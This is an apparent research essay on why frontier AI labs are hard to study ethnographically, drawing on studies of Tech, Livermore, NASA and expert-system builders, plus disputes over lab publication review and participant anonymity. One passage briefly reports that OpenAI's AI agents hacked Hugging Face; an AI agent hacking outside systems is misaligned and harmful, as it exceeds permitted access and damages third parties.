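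Legal caution is hard to separate from secrecy, though it can persist when there is nothing secret to protect. The Information reported that OpenAI had required departing employees to sign non-disparagement agreements to keep their vested equity, a policy it has since dropped. The Information also reported that when AIWI asked AI companies to publish their whistleblowing policies, one responded with a cease-and-desist letter. Such a company seems unlikely to admit an ethnographer for six months. Some employees still speak out despite the risk. A later AIWI resource on insiders who raised concerns covers six named cases and 16 anonymous ones, and AIWI says that anonymous disclosures through journalists now far outpace public ones.

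Lack of staff time is a less well-supported explanation. Groves and colleagues sent 47 personal invitations and received 12 explicit refusals. A couple of those who refused cited burnout, and the researchers suspected that worries about speaking candidly also played a part. At least 23 others neither refused nor took part, for unknown reasons. Lack of time also explains the absence of interviews better than the absence of observation, since an ethnographer can sit in on a meeting that would have happened anyway. Someone would have to arrange and supervise the visit, but this would burden the company more than each engineer.

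The relevant teams can be very small. Anthropic's societal impacts team had nine researchers, according to index.vn's *Anthropic's nine-member AI safety team tasked with guarding against risks*. Colleagues could easily recognize an unnamed participant in a study of nine people. This may deter participants, but it doesn't prevent fieldwork, which often concerns small groups. The journalist Hayden Field (2025) profiled the same team in *It's their job to keep AI from destroying everything* and named its founder. Small numbers are mainly a problem for researchers who promise anonymity. Three of the 12 people interviewed by Groves and colleagues refused to let them use any quotations, even with identifying details removed.

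Academics may also have put too little effort into getting into the labs. Nelson (2026), in an essay for the journal *Daedalus*, argues that social science is especially well suited to focusing on the people most affected by technological change, and that priority would send researchers to workers and users before engineers. But Groves and colleagues and Deng and colleagues both ask for ethnographic work in labs. In the survey by Bo and colleagues, researchers in AI safety and ethics wanted to do field studies more than laboratory studies. On a scale from 0 to 4, they rated lack of time 2.6 as a barrier, and a preference not to do research with people 1.3. One interviewee said field research might take ten times as long for a smaller study. The survey wasn't about fieldwork in companies, but it suggests that lack of time matters more than lack of interest.

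This evidence doesn't show how often frontier labs turn ethnographers down. Alvarado Garcia and colleagues say that entry is constrained, but they don't report asking a company to let them observe. Labs may refuse nearly every request, or they may receive very few because researchers expect to be refused. Researchers who have asked could help by publishing what they requested and how the company responded.

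## Workplace ethnographies as models for studying AI labs

Social scientists have studied guarded technical workplaces before, including a nuclear weapons laboratory. The four studies below all began in the 1980s, and the researchers gained access in very different ways.

| Researcher | Site | Time | Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gideon Kunda | Engineering division of a large American technology company, called "Tech" in print | About a year | Observed and interviewed inside, with the company's permission |
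| Hugh Gusterson | Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, which designs nuclear weapons | About two and a half years | Lived in the town, without clearance for secret work |
| Diane Vaughan | NASA, the American space agency, and one of its contractors | About nine years | Used public archives and freedom-of-information requests, then interviews |
| Diana Forsythe | Several laboratories that built expert systems | Several years, starting in 1986 | Worked alongside the builders as a participant observer |

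### Kunda and normative control

Kunda's *Engineering culture* (1987), an MIT doctoral thesis that became a book in 1992, studied Tech, a company that had grown from a couple of hundred employees to tens of thousands. Kunda watched meetings and company rituals, interviewed staff and read Tech's writing about itself. According to Talking About Organizations' *Engineered Culture and Normative Control*, managers tried to teach newcomers that the company's formula for success was hard work, sacrifice and belief in the company.

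Kunda's main finding was that Tech's informal, flexible workplace was also a way of controlling people. *Normative control* is an employer's attempt to get the effort it wants from employees by shaping, in Kunda's words, "the underlying experiences, thoughts and feelings that guide their actions" (quoted in Grugulis, Dundon and Wilkinson, 2000, *Cultural control and the "culture manager"*). A company that relies on rules might order engineers to work on Saturday, but under normative control they come in without being told, because they would feel bad about letting the company down.

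Normative control differs from deception, in which managers get employees to believe something the managers know is false. Managers can practice normative control while believing everything they say, and employees can recognize it. The sociologist W. Richard Scott, quoted by Kunda's publisher, Temple University Press, notes that cultural pressure affects employees even when they know about the manipulation and keep a mental distance from the official ideology. Normative control also differs from rule-breaking, since the company usually advertises its culture.

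The engineers Kunda studied often mocked the company's culture but still worked very long hours. An interviewer who met one of them for an hour might have judged the engineer a believer or a cynic, depending on the day. Kunda could hear how people talked both during a senior manager's presentation and afterwards.

Grugulis and colleagues studied a British software consultancy with about 150 employees that managed its culture especially openly. Its "culture manager" told the researchers that culture was "a managerial tool" meant to make staff loyal. She had a budget of £250,000 a year, or nearly £1,700 per employee, for weekends away, charity events and fancy dress. In a survey, 89% of respondents said they were fully committed to the company. But the researchers concluded that recruitment, pay and interesting work mattered at least as much as the culture program. They also note that, in most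 academic accounts, managers rarely succeed in reshaping shop-floor culture.

Scholars still disagree about how well normative control works. *A holistic view on the opportunities and threats of normative control*, a review of 79 articles, describes enthusiasts in the 1980s, critics in the 1990s who feared something close to totalitarianism, and skeptics in the 2000s who thought employees were harder to manipulate than either group assumed. More recent critics study companies that encourage employees to "be themselves" and then make use of their individuality.

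A fieldworker in an AI lab could study whether employees can treat the job as just a job by watching what happens after someone skips an optional talk about the company's mission or says at lunch that they came for the money. The mission is a form of control if colleagues begin to question the person's commitment and the best projects go to believers, but it probably isn't much of one if colleagues don't mind and the person keeps getting good projects. Interviews are a poor way to find this out because employees who have never broken these norms may not know there is a penalty.

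### Gusterson and the ethics of weapons work

Gusterson had been an anti-nuclear activist in San Francisco. He became interested in weapons scientists after debating one who unexpectedly impressed him, and in 1987 he moved to Livermore, California, to study them. The fieldwork lasted two and a half years, according to MIT Technology Review's *Inside the Bomb Factory* (1997). Gusterson couldn't watch anyone design a weapon, so he relied on interviews and on getting to know scientists outside work. This approach grew into the polymorphous engagement he later recommended to other researchers.

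The resulting book, *Nuclear Rites* (1996), describes people who had thought about the morality of their work and were comfortable with it. They believed nuclear weapons prevented war by deterring attack. MIT News' *Anthropologist explores weapons-science culture* lists findings that surprised Gusterson: the scientists didn't fear the weapons they made, three-quarters of them were active Christians, and an unexpected number were liberals who had opposed the Vietnam War.

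Gusterson looked for the source of this confidence in the laboratory's routines as well as in arguments. Newcomers learned what they couldn't tell their families, picked up their colleagues' dark humor, and eventually took part in a nuclear test. Gusterson writes in the Institute for Advanced Study's *How Do You Know a Nuclear Weapon Works* that tests checked the weapons, served as an apprenticeship, and helped decide who ranked above whom. A scientist in an interview could have recited the argument for deterrence without mentioning any of this, since it would have seemed irrelevant.

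Others who knew the laboratories were less impressed by the scientists' moral seriousness. Passages from the book reproduced by the Los Alamos Study Group quote Donald King, an administrator who quit and joined the antinuclear movement. King thought most employees had taken the job because they needed work and the pay was good, and had never given its morality much thought. Debra Rosenthal, who wrote about two weapons laboratories in New Mexico, said ethics was never a topic of conversation there.

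King had switched sides, and Rosenthal was describing different laboratories, but they may still be partly right. Someone can take a job for the salary and learn the moral case for it later, when a neighbor or a minister asks. An interviewer who asks about ethics will also hear about ethics, so it would help to know how often the subject came up when Gusterson hadn't raised it. Readers can at least see how some of the people he studied reacted, because the book ends with 14 pages of comments from nine of them, including laboratory workers, church leaders and activists, according to Danny Reviews' *Nuclear Rites* (1998).

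Gusterson also returned to the subject for decades, so he saw the laboratory reverse its position on nuclear testing. In the 1980s its official position was that nobody could be sure aging weapons would work without continued tests. In May 1993 the energy secretary, Hazel O'Leary, made the laboratory directors debate this with three independent physicists. On the second day, one director volunteered that the laboratories could manage without tests if they kept the same resources. The laboratories got a program that at first cost $4.5 billion a year, and within a decade Livermore's staff had built a consensus that they could be sure of the weapons without testing them.

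The program paid for supercomputers and a giant laser, which gave scientists new ways to study weapons, so funding alone may not explain their technical judgment. Gusterson interviewed ten people who attended the 1993 meeting, and their accounts differ, though all agree that it went badly for the directors.

For an AI lab, the equivalent question is whether employees arrive believing that building advanced AI is the ethical choice or learn to believe it there. A fieldworker could interview a group of new employees in their first week, record their reasons, and follow them through a major launch. If they arrived with the argument fully formed, perhaps from the AI safety community and its epistemic culture, the lab selects believers. If they start with different reasons but after six months all give the same ones in the same phrases, the lab is teaching them.

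### Vaughan and the normalization of deviance

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch on January 28, 1986, killing its crew of seven. Rubber O-rings had failed to seal a joint in one of the booster rockets. The night before the launch, engineers at the boosters' manufacturer had objected to launching in the cold. A presidential commission concluded that NASA's managers, under pressure to keep to the schedule, had known about the danger and broken the agency's own rules.

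Vaughan, a sociologist who had written about corporate crime, chose the case as an example of misconduct. In *Theorizing disaster*, Vaughan (2004) explains how she learned that she was wrong. In the 13th month of the project, she checked the three most controversial alleged violations against NASA's procedures and found that all three actions complied. For example, a manager had repeatedly "waived" a launch constraint, which the commission took to mean that he had ignored it. At NASA, a waiver was a signed document that an official could issue only after an extra engineering review.

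*Normalization of deviance* is the gradual process by which people in an organization come to accept as normal something they first saw as a warning sign and that outsiders would consider unacceptable. When NASA's engineers found unexpected damage to an O-ring after a flight, they analyzed it, decided the joint would still hold, and classed the damage as an acceptable risk. When the next flight succeeded, their decision became a precedent, and they judged later damage against the new standard. Vaughan traced decisions about the boosters back to 1977, before the shuttle had flown, and found that this cycle repeated launch after launch once flights began.

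NASA changed what it counted as acceptable, and each change went through the proper reviews, so the people involved had no reason to think they were breaking rules. Nobody had to be deceived either, since everyone involved knew about the damage. An organization made up entirely of honest people who follow the rules could therefore normalize deviance, which makes the idea more worrying than a story about bad managers. People now often use the phrase for workplaces where everyone has got used to breaking the rules, which does happen but is close to the opposite of what Vaughan found at NASA.

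Vaughan gave three reasons for the process. Work groups built up a shared belief that the risk was acceptable. Budget cuts and launch schedules made compromises between cost, time and safety seem like ordinary engineering. NASA's structure also hid how serious the problem was, a condition she calls *structural secrecy*. Engineers at the lowest level of review argued for a day over thick packages of charts, but at the top the same assessment was two pages long and took ten minutes.

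Vaughan didn't need NASA's permission for most of this research. The commission had demanded every document about the boosters and left more than 122,000 pages in the National Archives, along with about 9,000 pages of interviews by government investigators. She told Davies (*Risk in the rules*, 1996) that she put off talking to NASA staff because hindsight would distort what they said after such a public event. She interviewed five key managers in 1992, once she knew enough to ask questions the commission hadn't.

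The documents contradicted memory and testimony in ways that interviews would have missed. The commission reported that a NASA technician, Leon Ray, had called the booster design "unacceptable" in 1977. His memo said that making no change was unacceptable, and he later helped carry out changes he had suggested. Fifteen working engineers took part in the discussion the night before the launch, but the commission called only the seven who had opposed launching to testify. Researchers who interview mainly ethics staff or whistleblowers similarly risk hearing from the people who objected and having to guess what everyone else was thinking.

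When Vaughan sent her manuscript to the people she had interviewed, they made minor factual corrections and accepted her interpretation, with one exception. Roger Boisjoly, the engineer who had objected most strongly to the launch, told her, "You make us sound like puppets." The others' agreement is only moderately good evidence for her interpretation, since it cleared several of them of wrongdoing. Boisjoly's complaint also has some merit, because an account that uses culture to explain why people went along has trouble explaining why he objected.

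Vaughan's book ended with a warning that the same pressures were returning. In 2003, NASA lost a second shuttle, Columbia, after foam struck its wing. NASA had long tolerated foam damage. The similarity is good support for the theory, but the official report on Columbia isn't independent confirmation, because Vaughan wrote one of its chapters. *NASA Revisited* describes how the agency she had once studied from a distance then invited her to advise on reform.

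In an AI lab, a fieldworker could study whether the lab changes the model, delays the release or relaxes the standard when a model fails a safety test. The lab would have to write down before each test which results would stop a release, and the fieldworker would then follow several releases. If bad results lead to delays or repairs, the lab is keeping to its standard, but if each exception becomes the starting point for the next, the lab is normalizing deviance.

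A lab may have good reasons to relax a standard, such as learning that a test exaggerated the danger, but NASA's engineers also thought they were learning from experience. It would help to note whether the team justifies the change with new evidence about the hazard or mainly with the fact that nothing went wrong last time.

### Forsythe and the builders of expert systems

Ethnographers have studied AI laboratories before, though the AI was very different. From 1986 the anthropologist Diana Forsythe studied people who built expert systems, programs that applied rules to imitate a specialist such as a doctor. She worked among them, attended their meetings and later joined a project to build software for migraine patients. Most of her sites were universities, which are easier to enter than companies. *Studying Those Who Study Us* (2001), published after her death, collects her essays.

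The builders, who called themselves knowledge engineers, interviewed an expert and turned the answers into rules. Forsythe found that they treated knowledge as a substance they could extract from the expert's head and put into a machine. The rules tended to leave out anything the expert knew how to do but couldn't put into words, as well as disagreement between experts. When the system failed in ordinary use, the builders were inclined to blame the users.

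Forsythe also noticed that knowledge engineers had a narrow idea of their own work. When asked what they did, they talked about writing programs and solving problems, but she saw them spend much of the day in meetings, answering messages, supervising students and looking after equipment, little of which they counted as real work. Interviews alone would have missed this, because the engineers weren't hiding anything and would have given any interviewer the same answer.

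Expert systems went out of fashion, but AI companies still pay specialists to write model answers and grade a model's responses. A fieldworker could ask whether the builders notice the human judgments that go into their models. The best place to look is probably a meeting where two doctors have graded the same medical answer differently. A team that treats the difference as noise and averages the scores is doing roughly what Forsythe described, unlike one that asks the doctors why they disagree and changes the instructions or the model's intended behavior.

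### Why a lab can't install a safety culture

In *Unsafe at any AUC* (July 2026), Kroll, Smart and colleagues warn companies that read Vaughan against trying to buy a better culture. (AUC is a common measure of how well a model performs on a test.) They review research on disasters such as Challenger, Chernobyl and the Boeing 737 MAX crashes, and draw six lessons they think AI developers haven't learned, about poor perception of risk, bad incentives, constant rush, suppression of bad news, the assumption that safe parts make a safe system, and blaming operators or users.

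Following the sociologist Susan Silbey, Kroll and colleagues say that engineers tend to treat culture like an operating system they can install. In their view, culture affects which actions people see as possible and legitimate, but it doesn't carry out those actions. It may allow a junior pilot to overrule a senior one, but this only works if the airline has already decided to accept the cost of the resulting delay. Grugulis and colleagues' study of a consultancy supports this view, because the firm's expensive culture program depended on careful hiring and good pay.

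Kroll and colleagues recommend involving people who look for the worst case, but cite experiments in which an appointed devil's advocate had little effect when colleagues knew the dissent was only a role. A lab could hire and publicly announce an official critic without becoming any safer. A fieldworker would need to find out whether the critic sees the relevant results, is safe from retaliation and has ever changed a decision.

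Kroll and colleagues use Challenger to show that dissent needs protected channels and real influence. This holds for the night before the launch but fits the earlier flights less well, because nobody was dissenting then and a stronger channel wouldn't have helped much. According to Vaughan, the engineers who later objected had themselves written the analyses that classed O-ring damage as acceptable, and NASA's reviews were already adversarial and open to all.

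Kroll and colleagues take their positive example from the technology industry. Site reliability engineers, who keep large online services running, work with an *error budget*, an agreed amount of failure allowed over a period. Once a service exceeds its budget, new features can be delayed. Executives can usually override the limit, but this is deliberately difficult and requires a written review afterwards. Kroll and colleagues think the system works because leaders commit themselves in advance. They admit that the company has its own reason to keep this commitment, since downtime hurts it too, and that it may lack such a reason when the harm falls on outsiders.

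The paper synthesizes earlier research and includes no fieldwork in an AI company, so its claims that AI companies' safety reviews lack veto power and that unwelcome findings go through lawyers and press officers are best read as hypotheses to check at a particular lab. Its cases are also all disasters. Plenty of organizations rush and discourage bad news without ever having a disaster, so these cases alone can't show how dangerous those habits are.

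Kroll and colleagues go further and reject the question of risk from hypothetical future AI, which they think distracts from systems in use. Many safety staff at frontier labs would disagree. The lessons Kroll and colleagues draw about organizations don't depend on this view, since a lab worried about a future system can rush its tests just as easily as one worried about biased hiring software.

### How far AI labs resemble these workplaces

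Livermore is the closest match to AI labs on secrecy. Its scientists couldn't take work home or discuss it in detail. Staff at AI labs sign confidentiality agreements, though breaking one mostly risks their jobs and money, while a weapons scientist could go to prison. MIT News also describes people who chose Livermore for its strong funding and relative freedom, without the grant applications and tenure system of a university. AI researchers who leave academia for a lab's computing power could give similar reasons.

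Tech, Livermore and the frontier labs all have a sense of mission, but it is mainly Livermore and the labs that share the belief that others would build the technology anyway. Anthropic, for example, has argued that if powerful AI is coming regardless, developers who care about safety should be among the leaders. Livermore's history suggests a way to test how much this belief matters. In 1985 the Soviet Union stopped its nuclear tests for 18 months and challenged the United States to do the same. Livermore kept arguing for tests, on the grounds that aging weapons might be unreliable. An ethnographer at an AI lab could watch how the lab responds if a competitor slows down. If the lab also slows down, competition was probably the real reason for its speed. If its managers find another reason to continue, competition probably wasn't the only reason.

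The differences are at least as important for anyone planning a study.

| | Classic studies | Frontier labs | What changes for the researcher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ownership | Livermore and NASA belonged to the state | Private companies | Fewer records reach public archives |
| Staff turnover | Livermore's scientists had trouble showing other employers their secret work | Experts are in demand and can move easily | People who objected may already have left |
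| Pay | Mainly salaries | Salaries and shares, which can be worth a fortune | Belief in the mission is hard to separate from financial interest |
| Speed | NASA's slide took nearly a decade | Several model releases a year | There are more decisions to observe, but the technology changes between them |
| Product | Outsiders can't try out a warhead | Members of the public use the models | Researchers can compare what staff say with how the product behaves |

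Kunda studied a private company, which is closer to an AI lab in ownership, so that study is the better guide to negotiating access. Turnover complicates all the questions above. Kroll and colleagues note that leading AI experts do change employers over how seriously they think a company takes safety. If everybody at a lab agrees, the lab may therefore have persuaded its staff, or the people it didn't persuade may have left. A fieldworker would have to interview former employees to find out. High turnover wouldn't necessarily protect a lab from normalizing deviance, since at NASA the same pattern of decisions continued while the people making them changed.

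Employee shares may be the hardest problem for a study of normative control. Kunda defines this control as working through more than money, but shares give employees a financial reason to be committed. A researcher could compare employees who have been able to sell their shares with those who are still waiting. If commitment to the mission falls sharply after people sell, it probably depended largely on money.

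Vaughan could trace one type of joint through years of flights, but a lab may replace a model before anyone has seen the same fault twice. Normalization might then show up in the tests and release procedures, which tend to last longer than any one model.

Recent AI researchers have borrowed from these studies only in part. Kroll and colleagues used Vaughan's findings but not her method. Seaver drew on Gusterson's approach, as did Cheon and Erickson, but none of them used it to study a frontier lab.

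Researchers could use Vaughan's method without being invited into a lab, but they would need a public inquiry with the power to demand documents, and probably a serious accident to prompt one. They can do a smaller version now by saving the safety policies and test reports that labs publish, before the labs revise them, and comparing each version with what staff later say they intended.

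## When employees study their own employer

An *employee-researcher* is a person who publishes research on their own employer's practices. Employee-researchers at a frontier lab already have inside access, so they can study things that outside ethnographers have so far been unable to reach. But the company pays them and can usually stop them from publishing.

Other researchers have looser ties to companies. Some people who work at one company interview practitioners at others. Some academics accept a company's money or data, or spend time there as guests, as Caitlin Petre did at Chartbeat. The company can't fire these academics, but it can withhold further funding, data or access. Former employees no longer risk their jobs, but they may have confidentiality agreements or a grievance, and their knowledge starts going out of date once they leave.

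Roughly 32 of the 161 papers (20%) reviewed by Deng and colleagues have an industry author, and at least 11 of those must also have an academic author. The count doesn't show how many of the 32 concern the authors' own companies. Most of the review team also works in industry, at Microsoft Research. Their conclusion that responsible AI work has become more professional is convenient for large technology companies, but they also report at length that the same companies understaff this work.

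### Rakova, Microsoft and Anthropic

Rakova and colleagues mainly studied organizations other than their own. The four researchers worked at the consulting firm Accenture, the music service Spotify and the Partnership on AI, a nonprofit that large technology companies helped found. They asked an industrial-organizational psychologist and practitioners at three organizations to review their questions. They also talked with participants before and after the interviews to build trust, and thought people spoke more openly because the interviewers already understood the job. Several participants still asked to check the written notes to make sure nobody could identify them.

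The study recommends, roughly, that companies reorganize their responsible AI work, and Accenture could profit if they decided they needed help doing so. That doesn't make the recommendation wrong, but it does mean that industry authors don't always benefit from describing other companies favorably.

Microsoft Research staff have co-written some of the field's best-known interview studies, including Kenneth Holstein's 2019 study of fairness work. Duran and colleagues' study of responsible AI advocates is closer to self-study, because most of its participants worked at the same company as two of the researchers. Both studies describe staff struggling to get support for this work. Companies evidently let their researchers publish some criticism, at least when it concerns the industry as a whole or comes with advice on how to improve.

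The clearest example of self-study is *How AI Is Transforming Work at Anthropic*, for which Anthropic (2025) surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers in August 2025 and interviewed 53 of them. The company recruited 68 of the respondents through posts on Slack, its internal chat service, and the other 64 by directly messaging 207 people on 20 teams chosen from the organizational chart. It also used software to analyze 200,000 records of employees' sessions with Claude Code, its programming tool, from February and August 2025.

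On average, employees said they used Claude in 59% of their work, up from 28% a year earlier, and that it made them 50% more productive, up from 20%. They estimated that without Claude, nobody would have done 27% of the work they used it for. In the interviews, one employee described "coming to work every day to put myself out of a job". Others feared losing the skills they needed to check Claude's code, and one senior engineer was sad that junior colleagues asked fewer questions.

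That last remark may not go against the company's interest, because investors in an AI company may be glad to hear that its product could replace engineers. One employee's comment that prompting Claude all day was "not very fun or fulfilling" is better evidence that the researchers could publish unwelcome opinions.

The published questionnaire, Anthropic's *Claude at Work Survey*, opens with questions about the respondent's name, team and start date. Anthropic acknowledges that people may have exaggerated Claude's benefits because they weren't anonymous. The answer choices may have made this worse. The productivity question had one option for getting less done, one for no significant change, and six for getting more done. More than half of respondents chose the lowest option for how much work they could fully delegate to Claude, 0–20%, which covers anything from none of their work to a fifth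 of it.

Other company data partly supports the self-reports. Engineers merged 67% more code changes per day after Anthropic adopted Claude Code, though a count of changes doesn't show how useful they were. The survey's 24 questions cover only respondents' backgrounds and use of AI, not how the company decides what to build or release.

### What insiders can do better

Employee-researchers get more replies. Of the people Anthropic's researchers messaged directly, 31% filled in the survey, while Field and colleagues interviewed only 14% of the researchers they invited. The comparison is rough, because a survey takes less effort than an interview and carries less risk. More than two-thirds of the Anthropic staff who were messaged didn't fill in the survey, which suggests they felt free to ignore the request.

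Employees can also use records that a company would rarely give to an outsider, such as the 200,000 Claude Code sessions, and they already know how the place works. Diane Vaughan took more than a year to find out what a "waiver" was at NASA, which any engineer there could have told her on her first day. But people who have worked somewhere for years may no longer notice what is odd about it. A NASA engineer who studied the agency's decisions about the O-rings might have thought there was nothing to explain.

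Insiders may also be able to act on their results. Anthropic said its researchers were discussing the findings with leaders and staff, extending the work beyond engineers, and expecting to share more concrete plans in 2026. An academic who found the same problems could publish them but would depend on someone at the company reading the paper.

### What a company can keep out of print

*Publication review* is a company's process for approving research before its staff submit it to a conference or journal. Companies do this for legitimate reasons, such as protecting trade secrets and customers' personal data. It becomes a problem when reviewers also consider whether the conclusions are convenient. Readers see only the approved papers, and they can't see the studies that staff never proposed because they expected a refusal.

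Participants also have reasons to be careful with an interviewer from their own company, who may know their manager or one day become their manager. A participant who would tell a stranger about a botched launch might not tell a colleague. None of this proves that companies suppress much research. Most disagreements over a paper probably end quietly with a few edits, though a few have become public.

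### Google and the language model paper

In 2020, Timnit Gebru, who co-led Google's ethical AI team, wrote a paper with colleagues and outside academics about the risks of large language models. MIT Technology Review's *We read the paper that forced Timnit Gebru out of Google* (2020) describes four: the cost and energy use of training, datasets too large to check for bias, the neglect of other kinds of research, and text convincing enough to fool people. Gebru's paper reviewed earlier research and didn't study Google's staff, so she wasn't strictly an employee-researcher. But the subject mattered to Google's business because the company used such a model in its search engine.

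Google approved the paper, and the authors submitted it to a conference. Managers then told Gebru to withdraw it. Platformer's *The withering email that got an ethical AI researcher fired at Google* reproduces her account and the company's. Gebru wrote that she had told the public relations and policy teams about the work before writing it, and that in two months they had only asked for updates. After ordering the withdrawal, Google offered to let her manager read criticisms to her from a confidential document, but wouldn't say who had written them.

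Jeff Dean, the head of Google's research division, replied that the authors had given reviewers one day's notice instead of the required two weeks. He also said the paper ignored recent research on making models more efficient and less biased.

Google's complaint about short notice is weak. According to Vice, Gebru submitted the paper for internal review on October 7 and Google approved it the next day. Vice also cites a letter from a Google protest group, whose data showed that most internal reviews took place just before the deadline and 41% after it. The group supported Gebru, but if its figures are right, Google often ignored its own rule.

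The complaint about missing research is harder to judge. *Stochastic parrots*, a post on the blog Language Log, quotes an account in which an outside academic found the paper "middle of the road", so it may well have had gaps. But the draft had 128 references, and MIT Technology Review found that it mentioned some of the research on smaller models and on measuring bias. Emily Bender, an academic co-author, said she was open to adding more. Nicolas Le Roux, another Google researcher, said the company's reviewers had always checked his papers for sensitive material, never for the quality of the literature review. Missing references call for revisions, which the conference's own reviewers could also have requested, and are a poor reason to order a withdrawal.

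Gebru set conditions for staying, including that Google reveal whom it had consulted. Google refused and said it accepted her resignation, but Gebru says it fired her. Google also objected to an email she had sent telling colleagues that their work on diversity was pointless, so the paper wasn't the only cause of her departure. Bender had tenure and spoke to reporters under her own name, but asked MIT Technology Review not to name the co-authors who still worked at Google, for fear of repercussions.

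The paper came out the following March, and anyone could judge it. If Gebru had quietly agreed to withdraw it, outsiders would probably never have heard of the disagreement. Press reports later described another layer of review at Google for "sensitive topics". Staff who wanted to test the company's own services for bias reportedly had to consult the legal, policy and public relations teams first.

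Google's dispute with Gebru also hurt its other researchers. VentureBeat (2020) reported that some computer scientists were refusing to review any of the company's AI papers until it changed its position on her.

### OpenAI's economists

Economist Tom Cunningham left OpenAI in September 2025. In an internal farewell message, he described a tension between doing serious research and acting as a "de facto advocacy arm" for the company, according to a WIRED report summarized in eWeek's *OpenAI Researcher Leaves, Accusing Company of Silencing Research*. WIRED's sources said at least one other member of the economic research team had also left. Gizmodo, summarizing the same report, adds that OpenAI had become more guarded about publishing negative findings, such as how many jobs AI might replace. Cunningham now works at METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities.

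OpenAI told WIRED that the team did rigorous research, including on where AI might cause disruption. Jason Kwon, the company's chief strategy officer, told staff that OpenAI should "build the solutions" as well as raise problems.

This evidence is thinner than in the Google case. Reporters there published both sides' emails and one outlet read the draft, whereas the public accounts of OpenAI depend mostly on WIRED's unnamed sources and don't identify a particular blocked paper. OpenAI has also published research on job losses since then. Axios' *New AI jobs risk paper posits less doom and gloom* (2026) reports that OpenAI's researchers put 18% of American jobs in the group with the highest near-term risk of automation, while suggesting that AI could increase demand for some kinds of work. OpenAI puts another 46% in a group that will see less immediate change. The company therefore hasn't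 banned the subject, though the optimistic framing fits Cunningham's account.

Kwon's reply resembles one that Dean made in 2020. Information Age quotes Dean as saying that describing risks without pointing to ways to reduce them "misses the mark". A company can reasonably want its researchers to help fix problems, but requiring this for publication would rule out a lot of good research, because people usually have to describe a problem before anyone can solve it. An interview study showing that managers overrule the safety team would be useful even if the interviewers didn't know how to fix the problem.

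Who runs a research team may matter as much as the review process. Fortune (2024) reported that OpenAI had disbanded its AGI Readiness team, which advised on preparing for very capable AI, and moved the team's economic researchers elsewhere in the company. Miles Brundage, the team's leader, left OpenAI and said he wanted more freedom to publish.

### The risk of talking to outsiders

In late 2026, OpenAI fired three members of its safety staff, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been the technical contact for METR, which OpenAI had asked to investigate how its AI agents came to hack Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI told Korbak verbally that he was fired for how he had communicated with METR. In a joint letter, the three wrote that the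 firings were making colleagues "afraid to speak".

OpenAI told Forlini that it had found a pattern of misconduct, including clear violations of its rules on handling information. It didn't link the firings to METR or the hack. It gave no details publicly, so neither outsiders nor employees can tell who is right. Employees who don't know exactly what got three colleagues fired will probably avoid anything similar, including interviews with academics.

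The law may not protect them. In *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* (Nolan, 2026), Charlie Bullock of the legal research group LawAI says that California protects whistleblowers who report to the government or inside their company, but not those who go to the press or private third parties. Bullock was discussing AI safety organizations and thinks the law probably shouldn't cover such disclosures. If Bullock is right about the current law, an employee who describes a safety problem to a university researcher would normally be unprotected too.

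### What a reader would need to know

Anthropic disclosed a lot about how its researchers collected their data but much less about how the company decided what to publish.

| Question | What Anthropic disclosed |
|---|---|
| How did the researchers find participants? | Slack posts and direct messages, with the number of responses to each |
| What did the survey ask? | The full questionnaire |
| Who commented on the work? | The names of 23 people who gave help or feedback, and four academics |
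| Who could have stopped publication? | Nothing |
| What did reviewers cut or change? | Nothing |
| Who could see the interview transcripts and named survey answers? | Nothing |

Readers could learn a lot from one sentence each on who had the final say (a research manager or the communications department), what they could object to (only trade secrets or anything they disliked), and what was cut. Researchers can describe cuts without revealing what was in them, for example by reporting that reviewers removed two figures for security reasons and softened one conclusion. Petre published a similar count after Chartbeat reviewed her excerpts.

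An employee may speak freely to two researchers but not if a vice president can read the transcript. Companies could avoid this problem by having a university hold the names and transcripts. This would be safer than releasing the transcripts, as Anthropic did with those from another interview project.

None of these disclosures would reveal a study that the company had rejected outright. To make such rejections visible, a company would have to announce each study when it began, so that outsiders could ask about any that never appeared.

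### How to test for bias

Deng and colleagues describe their database of the 161 papers as open, but they withhold the link to stay anonymous during peer review. A researcher with access could compare papers by industry authors with the rest. The comparison should use a specific outcome, such as whether a paper describes an occasion when managers overruled someone's concern about a product. The people coding the papers shouldn't know who wrote them. The researcher should also compare papers from similar years that used similar methods, because company practice has changed and an hour-long interview reveals more than a survey.

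There may be too few papers for this test to work well. If half of the 129 independent papers describe such an occasion, chance alone could easily produce a gap of up to about 19 percentage points between them and the 32 industry papers, so the test would miss a moderate bias. Some of the 32 are about other companies, so there are even fewer cases of self-study.

A gap between how often industry and academic authors report overruled concerns would be hard to interpret. Industry authors might report fewer because company reviewers removed them, because participants didn't mention them to a colleague, or because insiders knew some complaints were mistaken. A small gap wouldn't show that companies have no influence on the research, since papers they blocked aren't in the database and some of the academics may depend on company access or money.

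An experiment at a single company would give a clearer answer. Researchers could randomly assign half the participants to an interviewer from the company and half to one from a university, with the same questions and the same confidentiality promises. If people described more concerns that had been overruled to the university interviewer, they were probably holding back with their colleague. To measure the effect of publication review, the researchers would also have to give someone outside the company a copy of their draft before the reviewers saw it.

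## How an unnamed participant can be identified

Employees who tell an interviewer that their company ignores safety concerns usually rely on the researcher not to publish their names. But a reader may still identify an unnamed participant from the combination of details reported about them, which is called *deductive disclosure*. In an example from the Online Ethics Center's *Author's Commentary on "Keeping Things Private"*, a researcher studying teachers names the school district, and someone who knows the district recognizes a teacher from their age, gender and years of service.

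### Strangers and colleagues

Tolich (2004), in *Internal Confidentiality*, distinguished two promises that researchers often make as one. *External confidentiality* protects participants from being identified by people who took no part in the study. *Internal confidentiality* protects them from being identified by insiders, such as colleagues or neighbors who also spoke to the researcher. Changing names does much to prevent identification by outsiders, who are mostly strangers, but much less to prevent it by colleagues, who already know who joined when, who argued with whom and who uses which pet phrases.

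Internal confidentiality failed in *Fisher Folk* (1986), Carolyn Ellis's study of two fishing communities on Chesapeake Bay. Tolich and Tumilty report in *Practicing Ethics and Ethics Praxis* (2020) that Ellis replaced the residents' names with similar-sounding ones that began with the same letters. This helped Ellis keep track of people, but it also helped residents work out who was who. When another researcher read the book to residents who couldn't read it themselves, they recognized themselves and their neighbors and felt the book made them look stupid. In *Emotional and Ethical Quagmires in Returning to the Field* (1995), Ellis wrote about the conflicts that "erupted suddenly" when she returned. External confidentiality may well have held, because a reader in another state probably couldn't have identified any of these people.

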